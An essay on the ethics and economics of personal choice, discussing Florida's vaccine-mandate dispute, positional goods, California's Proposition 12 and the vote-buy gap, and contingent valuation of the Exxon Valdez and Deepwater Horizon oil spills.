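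Ladapo's own argument doesn't depend on any such claim. He said at an October 2026 hearing that the proposed change was about parents' rights, not whether vaccines are safe or effective, according to WLRN's *Proposed school, daycare vaccine changes challenged in administrative court* (2026). Asked on television the year before whether the state had estimated how many more people would fall ill, he answered "Absolutely not", according to WLRN's *Florida's plan to end vaccine mandates hits a road bump* (2026). Pedersen's *State hits pause on plans to remove school vaccine mandates* (2026) reports that he has also said other people's illness "cannot supersede" a parent's right.

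It is hard to defend a right to refuse vaccination that no amount of illness could outweigh, though such a right would make estimating the illness pointless. Suppose one unvaccinated child were certain to infect a whole ward of cancer patients. Few people would say that the patients' deaths had no bearing on whether the hospital could require visitors to be vaccinated. Anyone who accepts that an effect this large would matter needs to know how large the actual effect is, and the state should estimate it.

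Ines and Ruth can also accept every number in the table and still disagree. Ines may think that parents' freedom justifies 14 extra cases among other people's children, and Ruth may not. More research on measles won't settle that. They also can't each have the level of risk they prefer, because their children attend the same school and the share of pupils who are immune is a public good, like the layout of Federal Plaza.

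The people who challenged Florida's proposal include a 70-year-old with leukaemia. Most parents agree with them. In a poll by the health research organisation KFF and The Washington Post, 81% of parents supported school vaccine requirements, according to HealthDay's *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit A Wall In Florida* (2026). But the patient's claim doesn't depend on majority support, because a majority that voted to expose a few people to a serious risk for its own convenience would also need to justify doing so.

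### When a neighbour's gain feels like a loss

One person's choice can also make another worse off merely by changing how the two compare. If Tomas buys a bigger house, Ines may start to find her own house small, though it hasn't changed. Economists call a good "positional" to the extent that its value depends on what other people have.

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tried to measure this in *Is More Always Better?* (1998). They asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In the first, they would earn $50,000 a year while other people earned $25,000. In the second, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half their purchasing power to be ahead of others. But when the choice was about holidays, most people preferred four weeks while others had eight,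 rather than two weeks while others had one.

A survey of people at one Harvard school isn't a good guide to everybody, and it is easy to give up a hypothetical $50,000. In a more realistic test, described in *Inequality at Work* (2012), David Card and colleagues told a random selection of University of California employees about a website that listed their colleagues' salaries. Those paid less than the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied than similar employees who hadn't been told, and more likely to say they would look for another job. Those paid more than the median were no more satisfied. So comparison does seem to hurt people in real life, though this experiment tested the effect of learning about a gap that already exists.

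If a loss of satisfaction alone counted as harm, the harm principle would let society stop Tomas from earning more. Mill rejected this, arguing that although anyone who wins a job or passes a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment, the losers have no right to protection from it unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. Harsanyi proposed leaving out preferences based on envy, which would rule out part of Ines's complaint for a different reason.

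But not every comparison involves envy. Suppose Ines and Tomas are competing for the same job, and each buys an expensive suit to look better than the other. If both do it, neither gains an advantage and both have less money. The economist Robert Frank argues that much spending is like this, and proposes a tax that rises steeply with how much a person spends. If everyone bought a somewhat cheaper suit, their relative positions would stay the same and they could spend the savings on something else.

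Thomas Schelling, another economist, gave a similar example in 1973. Ice hockey players went without helmets because their opponents did, although many might have voted for a rule requiring everyone to wear one. Such a rule is easiest to justify if the people it restricts would choose it for themselves. It is harder to justify for someone like Omar, who likes expensive suits for their own sake and has no interest in what Tomas wears. A tax at least lets him keep buying the suits, and the case for it depends on whether others gain enough to justify what he pays.

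### Where to draw the line

Almost everything people do affects somebody else. Ines's drive to the tennis court puts pedestrians at slight risk, and if she goes to work with a cold, a colleague may catch it. Mill admitted that nobody is entirely isolated, and that people who seriously harm themselves usually hurt their families too. If any effect on another person justified a restriction, the harm principle would protect almost no freedom.

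Mill answered that society may step in when there is "definite damage, or a definite risk of damage", or when somebody breaks a particular duty to others. He thought nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but a soldier or a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. Even a definite risk only makes a restriction worth considering, since the restriction may do more damage than it prevents.

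The word "definite" sets no minimum size for the risk. A reasonable threshold would depend on how bad and how likely the harm is, whether the people at risk can avoid it, and how much of a burden prevention places on others. Most of these factors support counting measles as a large enough risk. It can kill, it spreads very easily, and a baby can do nothing to avoid it, while for most children prevention takes two injections. A cold also spreads easily, but it is usually mild, and keeping everyone with a cold at home would force many offices to close every winter.

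The formula 1 − 1/R₀ gives the level of immunity at which outbreaks die out, but people still have to judge whether stopping them is worth a mandate. They also have to decide whose injuries count, and people who agree that injuries to babies count may disagree about whether injuries to pigs do.

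## Proposition 12: when some see a food choice as a moral question

In November 2018 California's voters approved Proposition 12, a ballot measure on how farmers confine egg-laying hens, breeding pigs and calves raised for veal. Tidgren reports in *California's Proposition 12 Survives Supreme Court Challenge* that it won 63% of the vote. People who disapproved of keeping a sow in a narrow stall could already choose not to buy the pork, but the measure stopped shops in the state from selling it to anyone.

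The law forbids confining an animal so that it can't lie down, stand up, fully extend its limbs or turn around freely. A calf must have at least 43 square feet and a breeding pig 24, compared with about 14 in a conventional stall for a pregnant sow. Hens had to have at least one square foot each from 2020, and since 2022 farmers have had to keep them cage-free. The ban on sales covers eggs, veal and uncooked cuts of pork such as bacon and chops, including meat from a confined sow's offspring. It doesn't cover prepared foods that combine pork with other ingredients, such as pizza, which the law gives as an example, so a shop may sell Ines a ham pizza no matter how the farmer kept the sow.

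The ban applies wherever the farm is. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork but raise very few pigs, so most of the farmers affected live in states where nobody voted on the measure.

### The Supreme Court's ruling

Two trade associations, the National Pork Producers Council and the American Farm Bureau Federation, sued over Proposition 12. The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts infer that states may not unduly restrict that trade even where Congress has passed no law. The associations accepted that Proposition 12 treats Californian and out-of-state farms alike. They argued first that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business outside its borders. All nine Supreme Court justices declined to adopt such a general rule in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

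The producers' second argument relied on a 1970 case, *Pike v. Bruce Church*, under which a court may strike down a state law if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. They estimated that complying would add 9.2% to the cost of raising a pig. For the claim to proceed, a majority had to accept both that courts can weigh such costs against a moral benefit and that the complaint described a substantial burden on interstate trade.

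| Justices | Can courts weigh these costs and benefits? | Did the complaint describe a substantial burden? |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No |
| Barrett | No | Yes |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes |

Six justices answered yes to the first question and five to the second, but only four to both, so the producers lost by five votes to four. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote the main opinion, but neither of his reasons for rejecting the producers' second argument had a majority. Only three justices held that courts can't do the weighing, and only four held that the burden was too small. If the Court had voted on the two questions separately, the producers could have continued their case, as the four partial dissenters wanted, according to the ABA Journal.

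Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the burden was substantial, but wrote that California's interest in keeping out inhumane products "cannot be weighed on a scale opposite dollars and cents". Justice Sonia Sotomayor and Chief Justice John Roberts replied, in separate opinions, that courts often have to compare unlike things. Gorsuch wrote that policy choices like this one "usually belong to the people and their elected representatives". This rule of deference lets Californians decide what their shops may sell, unless Congress overrules them, without the Court judging how farmers should keep pigs.

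### Attempts to override the law

On 30 April 2026 the House of Representatives passed a farm bill with a provision called Save Our Bacon, which would stop states from applying such rules to meat from animals raised elsewhere. The Senate's agriculture committee left the provision out of the version it approved in September (Moynihan, *If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market*, 2026). Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa wants the final bill to protect farmers from a "patchwork of conflicting state mandates" (KIOW, *Ernst Welcomes Farm Bill Progress, More Work Needed*, 2026). Some farmers want to keep California's rules. Joe Maxwell, who raises hogs in Missouri and co-founded a group that opposes the provision, told Moynihan that he gets about 5% more for the hogs he sells in California.

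*Major victory* (Humane World for Animals, 2026) declares the provision defeated, which may be premature. *Clock is ticking on Farm Bill 2.0* (Wyant, 2026) reports that livestock rules were still holding up the farm bill on 4 December. Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify* reports that Congress was also considering adding a farm bill to a spending package due by 11 December. Opponents of Proposition 12 have also returned to the courts. On 30 June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge from Iowa's pork producers, and nine days later the Justice Department sued California, arguing that federal law on egg inspection overrides the state's rules on eggs.

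Both sides say that people should decide their own affairs. An Iowa farmer can say that the size of his stalls is Iowa's business, and a Californian can say that what California's shops sell is California's. A sale of Iowan bacon in Los Angeles fits both descriptions, which both leave out the sow. Lewd's evening could similarly be described as a man reading in his room or as an obscene book coming into the house.

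### "If you object, don't eat it"

Suppose Ines buys bacon from a farm that keeps its sows in stalls, and Ruth thinks that keeping them that way is wrong. Ines might argue as follows:

1. Each individual should decide matters that affect only that individual.
2. What Ines eats affects only Ines.
3. So Ines should decide what she eats, and Ruth can leave the bacon alone.

This is a good argument against somebody who merely finds pork disgusting. Mill used nearly the same case in *On Liberty*. He imagined a country whose Muslim majority forbids everyone to eat pork, and granted that its disgust was sincere. He thought the only sound objection to the ban was that the public has no business interfering with people's personal tastes and self-regarding concerns. But Ruth is complaining about what happened to the sow, not about how Ines's breakfast makes her feel, and Mill took complaints like hers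 seriously. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) he supported laws against cruelty to animals, and held that the reasons for protecting children by law apply just as strongly to animals.

Ruth therefore rejects step 2. In the model of free choice, an outcome was a list of what each person gets, and each person chose their own entry. Ines's list has entries for herself, Tomas and Ruth, and on that list her bacon changes only her own. Ruth's list has a fourth entry, for the sow. Buying the bacon helps pay for the stall, so it affects the sow's entry, which doesn't belong to Ines.

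If pigs are moral patients, the sow's injuries count. Anyone who tells Ruth to let people decide for themselves is already assuming that the sow's injuries don't count, which is what Ruth and Ines disagree about. The harm principle can't settle the disagreement either, because people have to agree on whose injuries count before they can apply it.

Abraham Lincoln made an argument of this form about slavery. The Kansas–Nebraska Act of 1854 let the settlers of each territory decide whether to allow slavery, and Senator Stephen Douglas, who sponsored the Act, defended this as self-government. Lincoln replied in a speech at Peoria, Illinois, that this defense depended on whether a Black person was a man. If he was, letting another man govern him destroyed self-government. Pigs differ from enslaved people in obvious and important ways, including that enslaved people could demand to govern themselves,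 and did. But Lincoln's reply shows that a rule that lets each person decide can leave out the individuals with the most to lose.

Putting the sow on the list isn't neutral either. A state that starts from Ruth's list rejects Ines's view of pigs, just as one that starts from Ines's list rejects Ruth's. A compromise between them isn't neutral either. Proposition 12 requires 24 square feet for the sow's sake, enough for her to turn around, but lets the farmer send her to slaughter. That implies a third view, that a pig's interests matter somewhat, but less than a person's. Leaving the sow off until everyone agrees also takes a side, because in the meantime farmers can treat her as if she didn't count.

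People can still give reasons for drawing the boundary in one place rather than another. There is strong evidence that pigs feel pain and fear, and most people think it is wrong to torture a dog. It is hard to accept both and still give a pig's suffering no moral weight. Ines could agree with this and still think that a pig's discomfort matters much less than a person's.

Even with the sow on the list, she can't choose for herself as Tomas can. Researchers can observe which pens pigs prefer and how hard they will work to reach them, but people have to decide what to do about the results. People who want the best for the sow may also disagree about the facts. Sows housed in groups sometimes fight, which individual stalls prevent. The American Veterinary Medical Association opposes Proposition 12, arguing that its requirements are "not scientifically based" and limit the care vets can give,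 according to Vet Times' *Farm Bill advances without controversial act amid welfare row* (2026). The Animal Welfare Institute has asked the association to withdraw its support for Save Our Bacon. If stalls were better for sows, Ruth would have a reason to change her mind without giving the sow any less weight.

Disputes about abortion have a similar form when they concern the moral status of the fetus, but they also involve a woman's claim over her own body, which has no parallel in buying bacon.

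### The case for leaving it to the buyer

Thoughtful people who know how farms work still disagree about how much a pig's interests count, and no experiment is likely to settle it. A law that takes one side makes people live by a moral view they have considered and rejected. A defender of personal choice can argue that when a disagreement is this deep, the state should leave people, including Ruth and Ines, free to live by their own views.

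The trouble is that the sow bears most of the cost if Ines turns out to be wrong. Some rough figures show what is at stake on each side. Suppose a sow has 25 pigs a year that reach the market, each pig yields 150 pounds of pork, and Ines eats 50 pounds a year. Her share of the sow is

50 / (25 × 150) = 1/75,

or about five days of one sow's confinement each year. The producers estimated that complying would cost about $13 a pig. Ines eats a third of a pig, so her share would be a little over $4 a year. Someone who gives the sow's interests even modest weight may think this a bargain. Ines, if she gives them none, would be paying $4 for nothing.

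Prices in the shops rose by more than that. Hannah Hawkins, Shawn Arita and Seth Meyer, economists at the US Department of Agriculture, found that in the first months of full enforcement the cuts of pork covered by the law cost about 20% more in California than they otherwise would have. If Ines used to spend $200 a year on those cuts, the same amount would now cost her $240. A wealthier voter, such as a lawyer, can feel good about the law and may hardly notice the extra $40, but somebody who cleans offices probably will notice it, and may have to give up meat that the lawyer can still afford.

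This is a strong objection to making poorer shoppers pay for the change, but a weaker argument for keeping sows in stalls, because a state can protect animals and also give low-income households money to cover the higher prices. Proposition 12 included no such payments.

Letting majorities ban whatever they think immoral is also dangerous. In his separate opinion in *Ross*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh asked whether a state could ban the sale of fruit picked by people living in the country unlawfully. Voters who defend Proposition 12 by saying that a majority may enforce its morals would have to accept that ban too. They can avoid this by appealing to the sow's suffering instead, since fruit can't suffer. But then they have to persuade Ines that the suffering matters enough, and winning 63% of the vote doesn't do that. A CEV that consulted only people would raise a similar problem, since it might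 include a minority of committed vegans but no pigs.

### Consumers and citizens

Ines might reply that most Californians don't really care about farm animals, because they went on buying the cheap bacon and eggs that they voted to ban. The philosopher Mark Sagoff offers a defence of such voters in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988). He distinguishes what people want for themselves as consumers from what they think the community should do as citizens. He once asked his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort at Mineral King, a wild valley in California's Sierra Nevada. Many would have enjoyed skiing there and few wanted to hike into the wilderness, but nearly all opposed the resort. Sagoff said he loved his car and hated the bus, but voted for candidates who promised to tax petrol to pay for public transport.

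Sagoff saw no contradiction in this, because the students were answering two different questions. A student who says she would enjoy skiing at Mineral King is reporting a want, which needs no more defence than a liking for olives. If she says nobody should build a resort there, she is making a claim about what everyone should do. Others can ask for her reasons, and she can be wrong. Sagoff therefore thought it was a mistake to treat her second answer as just another want and ask how strong it is.

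Whether people are acting as citizens or consumers doesn't depend on where they express their views. Somebody who refuses to buy bacon on principle is acting as a citizen, even in a shop, and people may be acting as consumers when they vote for whichever party will cut their taxes. We also can't use the distinction to decide whose view should win. The prosecutor in the *Lady Chatterley* trial was speaking as a citizen, and a jury of other citizens disagreed with him.

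### Voting for one egg and buying another

The gap between votes and purchases is easiest to measure for eggs, because shops sold both cage-free eggs and eggs from caged hens before the ban. Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, matched the 2018 results in 18,837 Californian voting precincts with sales data from nearby shops. On average, 62% of voters supported Proposition 12, but only 15% of the eggs sold were cage-free, a gap of 47 percentage points. Cage-free eggs cost $1.37 more per dozen.

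Their model shows that somebody can vote one way and shop the other without being inconsistent. Let λ be the amount, in dollars, that a person minds each dozen eggs from caged hens, whoever buys them. Switching to cage-free eggs spares the hens one dozen, so it is worth doing only if

λ ≥ 1.37.

If N other people buy caged eggs, a ban replaces their eggs as well, so that person gains from it if

λ(N + 1) ≥ 1.37.

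If a ban would also apply to 1,000 other buyers, a person has reason to vote for it if she would pay about a seventh of a cent to keep each dozen caged eggs from being sold. Someone who would pay ten cents per dozen will buy the cheaper eggs and still vote to ban them. The way farmers treat hens is a public good for everyone who cares about it, and one shopper can change very little alone. If this is right, telling Ruth not to buy caged eggs offers her only a tiny part of what she wants, which is for hens in general to be out of cages.

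The model is slightly too favourable to the winning side. Its threshold is so low that nearly everyone who cares about hens at all should vote yes, which implies that the 38% who voted no didn't care about hens. Some of them may have cared but voted no because they worried about their neighbours' food bills or thought their neighbours should choose for themselves.

Vukina and colleagues found that the gap was larger where the price premium for cage-free eggs was higher, and smaller where more voters had registered with right-leaning parties. Both results fit the model, but they also fit other explanations. A higher price discourages shoppers whatever their reasons for voting as they do, and conservative precincts would probably vote against such a law anyway.

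An earlier experiment gives the public-good explanation less support. In Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019), *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, participants first chose among a cookie made with caged eggs, a more expensive one made with cage-free eggs, a snack without animal products, and nothing. They then voted in groups on whether to ban the cheaper cookie, and if the ban passed, they had to choose again from what was left. The food and the money were real. In the control condition, about 80% of those who had chosen a snack with caged eggs voted to ban it.

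The gap in California may exist because shoppers and voters are different people, as *The private provision of animal-friendly eggs and pork* (Norwood, 2012) suggested. Vegans, for example, vote but buy no eggs. This can't explain the gap in the experiment, where the same people shopped and voted. Another possible explanation is that shoppers don't realise which eggs they are buying. Clear information about the eggs reduced the gap somewhat, but support for the ban was still 15 to 20 points higher than the market share of the cage-free snacks (Lusk, *Why don't we vote like we shop?*). Better labels would help some shoppers act on their values, but probably wouldn't close the gap.

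People may also vote yes because it feels good and a single vote is unlikely to change the result. If so, more of them should vote for the ban in large groups, where each vote is less likely to decide the result. The public-good explanation also implies this, because a ban in a large group affects more eggs. But when the experimenters compared groups of about five and about fifty, the gap was larger in the small groups. This is evidence against both explanations, though a group of fifty people choosing snacks may be too small to be a good guide to an election with millions of voters. Vukina and colleagues couldn't test the effect of group size, because all their precincts took part in one statewide vote.

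The experimenters doubted the other explanations, which left the possibility that people have different preferences when they shop and when they vote. Lusk calls this "perhaps not intellectually satisfying". Sagoff would probably be less troubled by it, since he expects people to give different answers to different questions. But saying that citizens and consumers want different things comes close to restating the result, and it would be consistent with a gap of almost any size between votes and purchases.

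Whether to trust the vote or the purchases depends on why they differ. If shoppers are misinformed, their purchases are a poor guide to their values, and the state should try labels before a ban. If each shopper is waiting for everyone else to change, a vote is better evidence of what they want. If they mainly vote to feel good, the vote overstates how much they are willing to give up. The experiment suggests this last worry is partly justified. After a ban, between 22% and 43% of those who had bought a cookie bought none, depending on the condition.

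Living with a ban doesn't seem to have turned most people against it. Faunalytics' *Are Consumers Willing To Give Up Animal Welfare Regulations?* describes a survey of 3,000 egg buyers in California, Massachusetts and Nevada, all of which require cage-free eggs. Researchers asked buyers how much cheaper eggs would have to be before they would vote to repeal the law, and 32.5% said no saving would be enough. The Californians who named a saving wanted $1.34 on average, on eggs that cost them $4.58. The savings were hypothetical, and people may find it easier to turn down money in a survey than in a shop.

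All these figures measure how much people care about hens when they vote, shop or answer surveys. They can help settle whether Californians wanted the law, but Ines and Ruth could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether a hen's interests count for their own sake.

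## The Exxon Valdez spill: putting a price on values about the world

On the night of 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef off the south coast of Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. Many Americans who had never been there, and never meant to go, thought that something terrible had happened. Californians who cared how farmers kept hens could buy cage-free eggs, and researchers could compare those purchases with votes, but people who cared about the oil in the Sound had no such product to buy.

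Economists say that these people place an existence value on the Sound, meaning that they value its being there in good condition even if they never use it. Resources' *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill* suggests that some want to keep it for future generations, while others simply feel responsible for looking after it. An existence value is world-directed because it concerns the state of the Sound, not anyone's experience of it.

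Suppose Ruth lives in Ohio and wants the Sound to be clean, while Omar would rather have cheaper petrol. In the model of free choice, each person's satisfaction depended only on what that person got. Ruth's satisfaction now has two parts,

u = v(x) + e(s),

where x is what she gets for herself and s is the state of the Sound. Ruth and Omar can each have a different x, but there is only one Sound, so s is a public good. Telling Ruth to choose for herself only lets her stay away from Alaska, which she was going to do anyway. It wouldn't help to show her forged photographs of clean beaches either. They might cheer her up, but she would refuse them if she knew what they were, because she wants the Sound to be clean and not just to believe that it is.

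### Asking people what they would pay

A fisherman can work out what a spill cost him from the fish he didn't catch and the price they would have fetched. Ruth's behaviour gives no such evidence, since she does the same things whether the Sound is clean or covered in oil. Leaving out losses like hers would make the bill much smaller. The economists Jerry Hausman, Gregory Leonard and Daniel McFadden later valued the recreation lost in the Sound at about $4 million. If polluters paid only for losses to people who used a place, ruining a remote wilderness would cost them little because few people go there. In 1989 a federal appeals court ruled that polluters could owe money for lost existence value too, so the State of Alaska needed a figure.

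The state hired economists who used contingent valuation, a survey method in which people say what they would pay for something that isn't for sale. The method treats a wish about the Sound like a taste for olives, as something a person would pay only a certain amount to satisfy. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) report in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* that they spent 18 months on the questionnaire. Interviewers then visited randomly chosen homes across the United States and spent almost half of a 40-minute interview explaining the facts. The interviewers said that the spill had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, that it threatened no Alaskan bird species with extinction, and that scientists expected the populations to recover within five years. They showed photographs of the area but none of oiled birds, which might have raised the amounts people said they would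 pay.

The interviewers then described a plan in which two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years, to prevent another spill or contain it. The oil companies would pay a special tax, and each household would pay a one-time tax. The interviewers asked people whether they would vote for the plan at a stated cost, which varied randomly between households.

| Cost to the household | Would vote for the plan |
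|---|---|
| $10 | 67% |
| $30 | 52% |
| $60 | 51% |
| $120 | 34% |

Everyone then voted again at a second price, higher for those who had said yes and lower for the rest. From the answers of 1,043 people, Carson and colleagues estimated a median willingness to pay of $30, meaning that half of all households would pay at least that much. They multiplied $30 by about 91 million English-speaking households and reported the result, $2.8 billion, to the state's attorney general in *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (1992).

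The median is an odd figure to multiply by the number of households. It is the highest tax that could win a referendum, which would give every voter equal weight, as a vote on *Tilted Arc* would have done. Adding up what everyone would pay requires the average, which is higher because some people would pay a great deal. Even counting each household at the lowest amount consistent with its answers, the average is about $54 and the total is $4.9 billion. About 40% of that total comes from the 9% of households that would pay more than $250. Carson and colleagues preferred the median because it was lower and depended less on statistical assumptions. This was cautious, but the $2.8 billion is neither the result of a vote nor the sum of what everyone would pay.

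Exxon settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion and spent over $2 billion more on responding to the spill and on restoration.

### The panel's conditions

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal agency responsible for rules on assessing damage from later spills, asked a panel of experts whether such surveys were reliable enough to use. The panel's chairmen were Arrow, who had doubted that different people's feelings could be meaningfully compared, and Robert Solow, another winner of the Nobel prize in economics. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) concluded in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* that the surveys were reliable enough if they met strict conditions.

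The panel said researchers should interview a random sample, preferably face to face, and get most of the people they approach to take part. They should describe the damage accurately and ask for a vote on a tax, as the Alaska team had. Just before the vote, they should remind people of similar places that the spill hadn't touched, and that money spent on the plan wouldn't be available for anything else. They should let people decline to answer, and ask the rest why they voted as they did. When choosing between methods, they should take the one likely to give the lower figure. The panel put the burden of proof on the researchers, and would call a survey unreliable if the answers didn't vary adequately with the size of the damage. A survey that passed could be "the starting point of a judicial process", with judges and juries free to depart from it.

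Even a good survey was likely to overstate what people would actually pay. In an experiment on preserving the flow of two rivers in Montana, people were more willing to say they would donate than to donate. The panel also warned against considering each answer in isolation. A household might sincerely offer $50 to prevent one oil spill, but it couldn't afford $50 for every spill, polluted river and hazy view that a researcher might ask about.

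The panel assumed that lost existence value is a real part of the damage. It considered how well anyone could measure the loss, but left open why Exxon should pay for it.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Exxon had hired economists too. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked shoppers at two malls near Atlanta what they would pay to cover waste-oil ponds where migrating waterfowl were landing and dying. Some shoppers read that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000, and others 200,000.

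| Birds saved each year | Average payment | Median payment | Average payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

None of the differences in payment was statistically significant. Economists describe sensitivity to scale with an elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which a payment rises when the quantity rises by 1%. Between the smallest and largest numbers of birds it is

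log(88/80) / log(200,000/2,000) ≈ 0.02,

so people would pay about 5% more to save ten times as many birds. Desvousges wrote in a preface to the 2010 edition that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

Arrow and colleagues found it hard to see why a consistent person would pay a substantial amount to save the first 2,000 birds and nothing for the next 198,000, even though people may care less about each extra bird after the first few thousand. They noted in possible defence of such answers that the questionnaires described 2,000 birds as much less than 1% of the population and 200,000 as about 2%. That difference might matter little to someone who wants the flocks to survive, though it would have to matter to someone who cares about each bird.

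A companion experiment on oil spills raised a problem for the yes-or-no vote that the panel recommended. When the researchers asked people whether they would pay $1,000, 34% said yes, but when people named their own figure, only 3% named $1,000 or more.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch offered an explanation in *Valuing Public Goods: The Purchase of Moral Satisfaction* (1992). They argued that people who agree to pay for a good cause are buying the satisfaction of contributing, and that helping with a small part of a problem can be about as satisfying as helping with all of it. Kahneman had already found that people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than those in one region. He and Knetsch also asked one group to rate how satisfying it would be to contribute to various causes, and the ratings predicted fairly well which causes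 other people would pay more for.

If this is right, much of what the survey measured was people's preferences about their own lives, not their values about the world. Ruth wants to feel that she has done her part, and she can satisfy that wish by giving to any charity she likes while Omar gives nothing. Letting each person choose would work as well here as it does for pizza. But Exxon would hardly owe Ruth anything for that wish, since the spill didn't stop her from giving.

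Hausman, who had worked for Exxon, and his fellow economist Peter Diamond rejected the method altogether in *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?* (1994). They thought people might be expressing a general attitude to the environment, enjoying the warm glow of giving, reacting against the oil company, or estimating what would be good for the country. Answers given for any of these reasons would not show a court what the person had lost. Hausman still held this view in 2012, when he wrote, in a line quoted by the OECD, that "no number is still better than a contingent valuation number".

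### The defenders' replies and the Gulf of Mexico

Defenders of contingent valuation replied that careful surveys do better than questionnaires filled in at a shopping mall. In the Alaska survey, Carson and colleagues found that people who expected another spill to do much more damage than the first would pay more to prevent it, and those who doubted the escort ships would work would pay less. This supports the defenders' case but is not conclusive, because people who already liked the plan may have talked themselves into expecting a worse spill. A different organisation used the same questionnaire two years later and got almost identical results, which shows that the answers were stable, but people could have been equally insensitive to scale both times.

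A larger test followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, in which a BP well released 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. *Putting a Value on Injuries to Natural Assets* (Bishop et al., 2017) reports a survey conducted for the government bodies responsible for the Gulf's natural resources. Interviewers asked 3,656 adults to vote on a plan to prevent a similar accident, which would cost each household a one-time sum of between $15 and $435. Kiderra (2017) explains in *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion* that the plan was to drill a relief well at the same time as the main one, so that a crew could cap a blowout in days instead of months.

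Some survey respondents heard about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips, while others also heard about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. The average household would pay at least $136 to prevent the shorter list of injuries and at least $153 to prevent the longer one. Multiplying $153 by 112.6 million households gives $17.2 billion. BP's 2016 settlement included $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources, but the reasoning behind that amount is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the survey influenced the settlement.

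This time people would pay more to prevent more damage, and the longer list won more votes at every price. But the extra $17 is only an eighth of $136, and less than twice its margin of statistical error. Whether it is enough depends on how much Americans care about turtles and coral once they have counted the birds and marshes, and nobody knew that before the survey.

McFadden and Kenneth Train edited a book of criticism that BP paid for. In *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*, Whitehead (2024) complains that the book's chapters contradict each other and rely on some poor data. He adds that its contributors have no objective basis for saying how sensitive to scale an answer must be. Whitehead had worked for Florida on its case against BP, but he doesn't dismiss every criticism. In his own survey, he estimated a 36% probability that people ignored the cost, and allowing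 for this halved what they appeared willing to pay.

Many of the researchers in this dispute have worked for an oil company or for a government with a claim against one. Kevin Boyle has done both, working on the bird study for Exxon and later on the Gulf survey. In a 2010 foreword to the bird study, he cited a review of 28 studies in which hypothetical payments exceeded real ones by a median of 35%.

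More recent research still finds a gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. Yoo (2025), in *Three Essays on the Validity of Stated Preference Methods*, studied hypothetical and real donations to several charities. Telling people how much benefit each dollar would bring raised the amounts they said they would give but didn't change their real donations. MARBEFES (2026), a European project on marine life, warns in a guide to such surveys that people may give inaccurate figures for things they don't know well, which for most Americans would include deep-water coral.

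### Would a clean Sound benefit Ruth?

Suppose researchers overcame all these problems and knew that Ruth would pay exactly $30 to keep the Sound clean. To claim the $30 for her as damages, a lawyer would still need to show that the oil had made her worse off. The oil frustrated one of her wishes, but that may not have made her worse off.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows they will never meet again. Elsewhere in the book, the stranger has a disease that people believe is fatal, and Parfit wants just as strongly for her to be cured. She recovers much later, when he has forgotten the meeting. If satisfying any desire benefits the person who has it, her recovery makes Parfit's own life go better. He thought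 that implausible, and it is hard to disagree.

Ruth's wish about the Sound is similar. If an escort ship prevents a spill she would never have heard about, the sea otters are better off, but it is hard to say what Ruth has gained.

An economist could answer that "better off" means having more of what one prefers. In that sense, the stranger's recovery does make Parfit better off, and the oil makes Ruth worse off. But if that is all "worse off" means, it is no longer obvious that anyone should compensate her. People usually think a loss calls for compensation because it damages somebody's life, and the definition doesn't show that the oil has damaged Ruth's.

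Ruth may also have been miserable when she saw the oiled birds on television. Her misery was a real loss, but she would have felt just as bad if the pictures had been fake, and would have felt nothing if she had missed the news. Sen made a similar distinction in *Rational Fools* (1977). He called your concern sympathy if knowing about the torture of others makes you sick, and commitment if you don't feel personally worse off but think torture is wrong and are ready to help stop it. A person's answer to the Alaska survey could include both, but only sympathy fits easily into a claim for damages.

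Parfit considered a narrower theory, that a person benefits only when desires about their own life are satisfied. This leaves out the stranger but may include some people who care about the Sound. If Lena has spent 20 years campaigning to protect it, the spill wrecks her life's work, and that seems bad for her even if she never finds out. Most people in the survey had no such connection. Only about half mentioned the Exxon Valdez when the interviewer asked them to name major environmental accidents caused by humans.

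Treating every wish about the world as part of its holder's welfare also has implausible consequences. Suppose 91 million households would each pay $30 to stop other people reading *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The method used to value the spill would put the damage from publishing the novel at $2.7 billion. A defender can reasonably reply that people have a right to read novels and that Exxon had no right to spill oil, but this requires deciding who has a right to what before adding up what people would pay.

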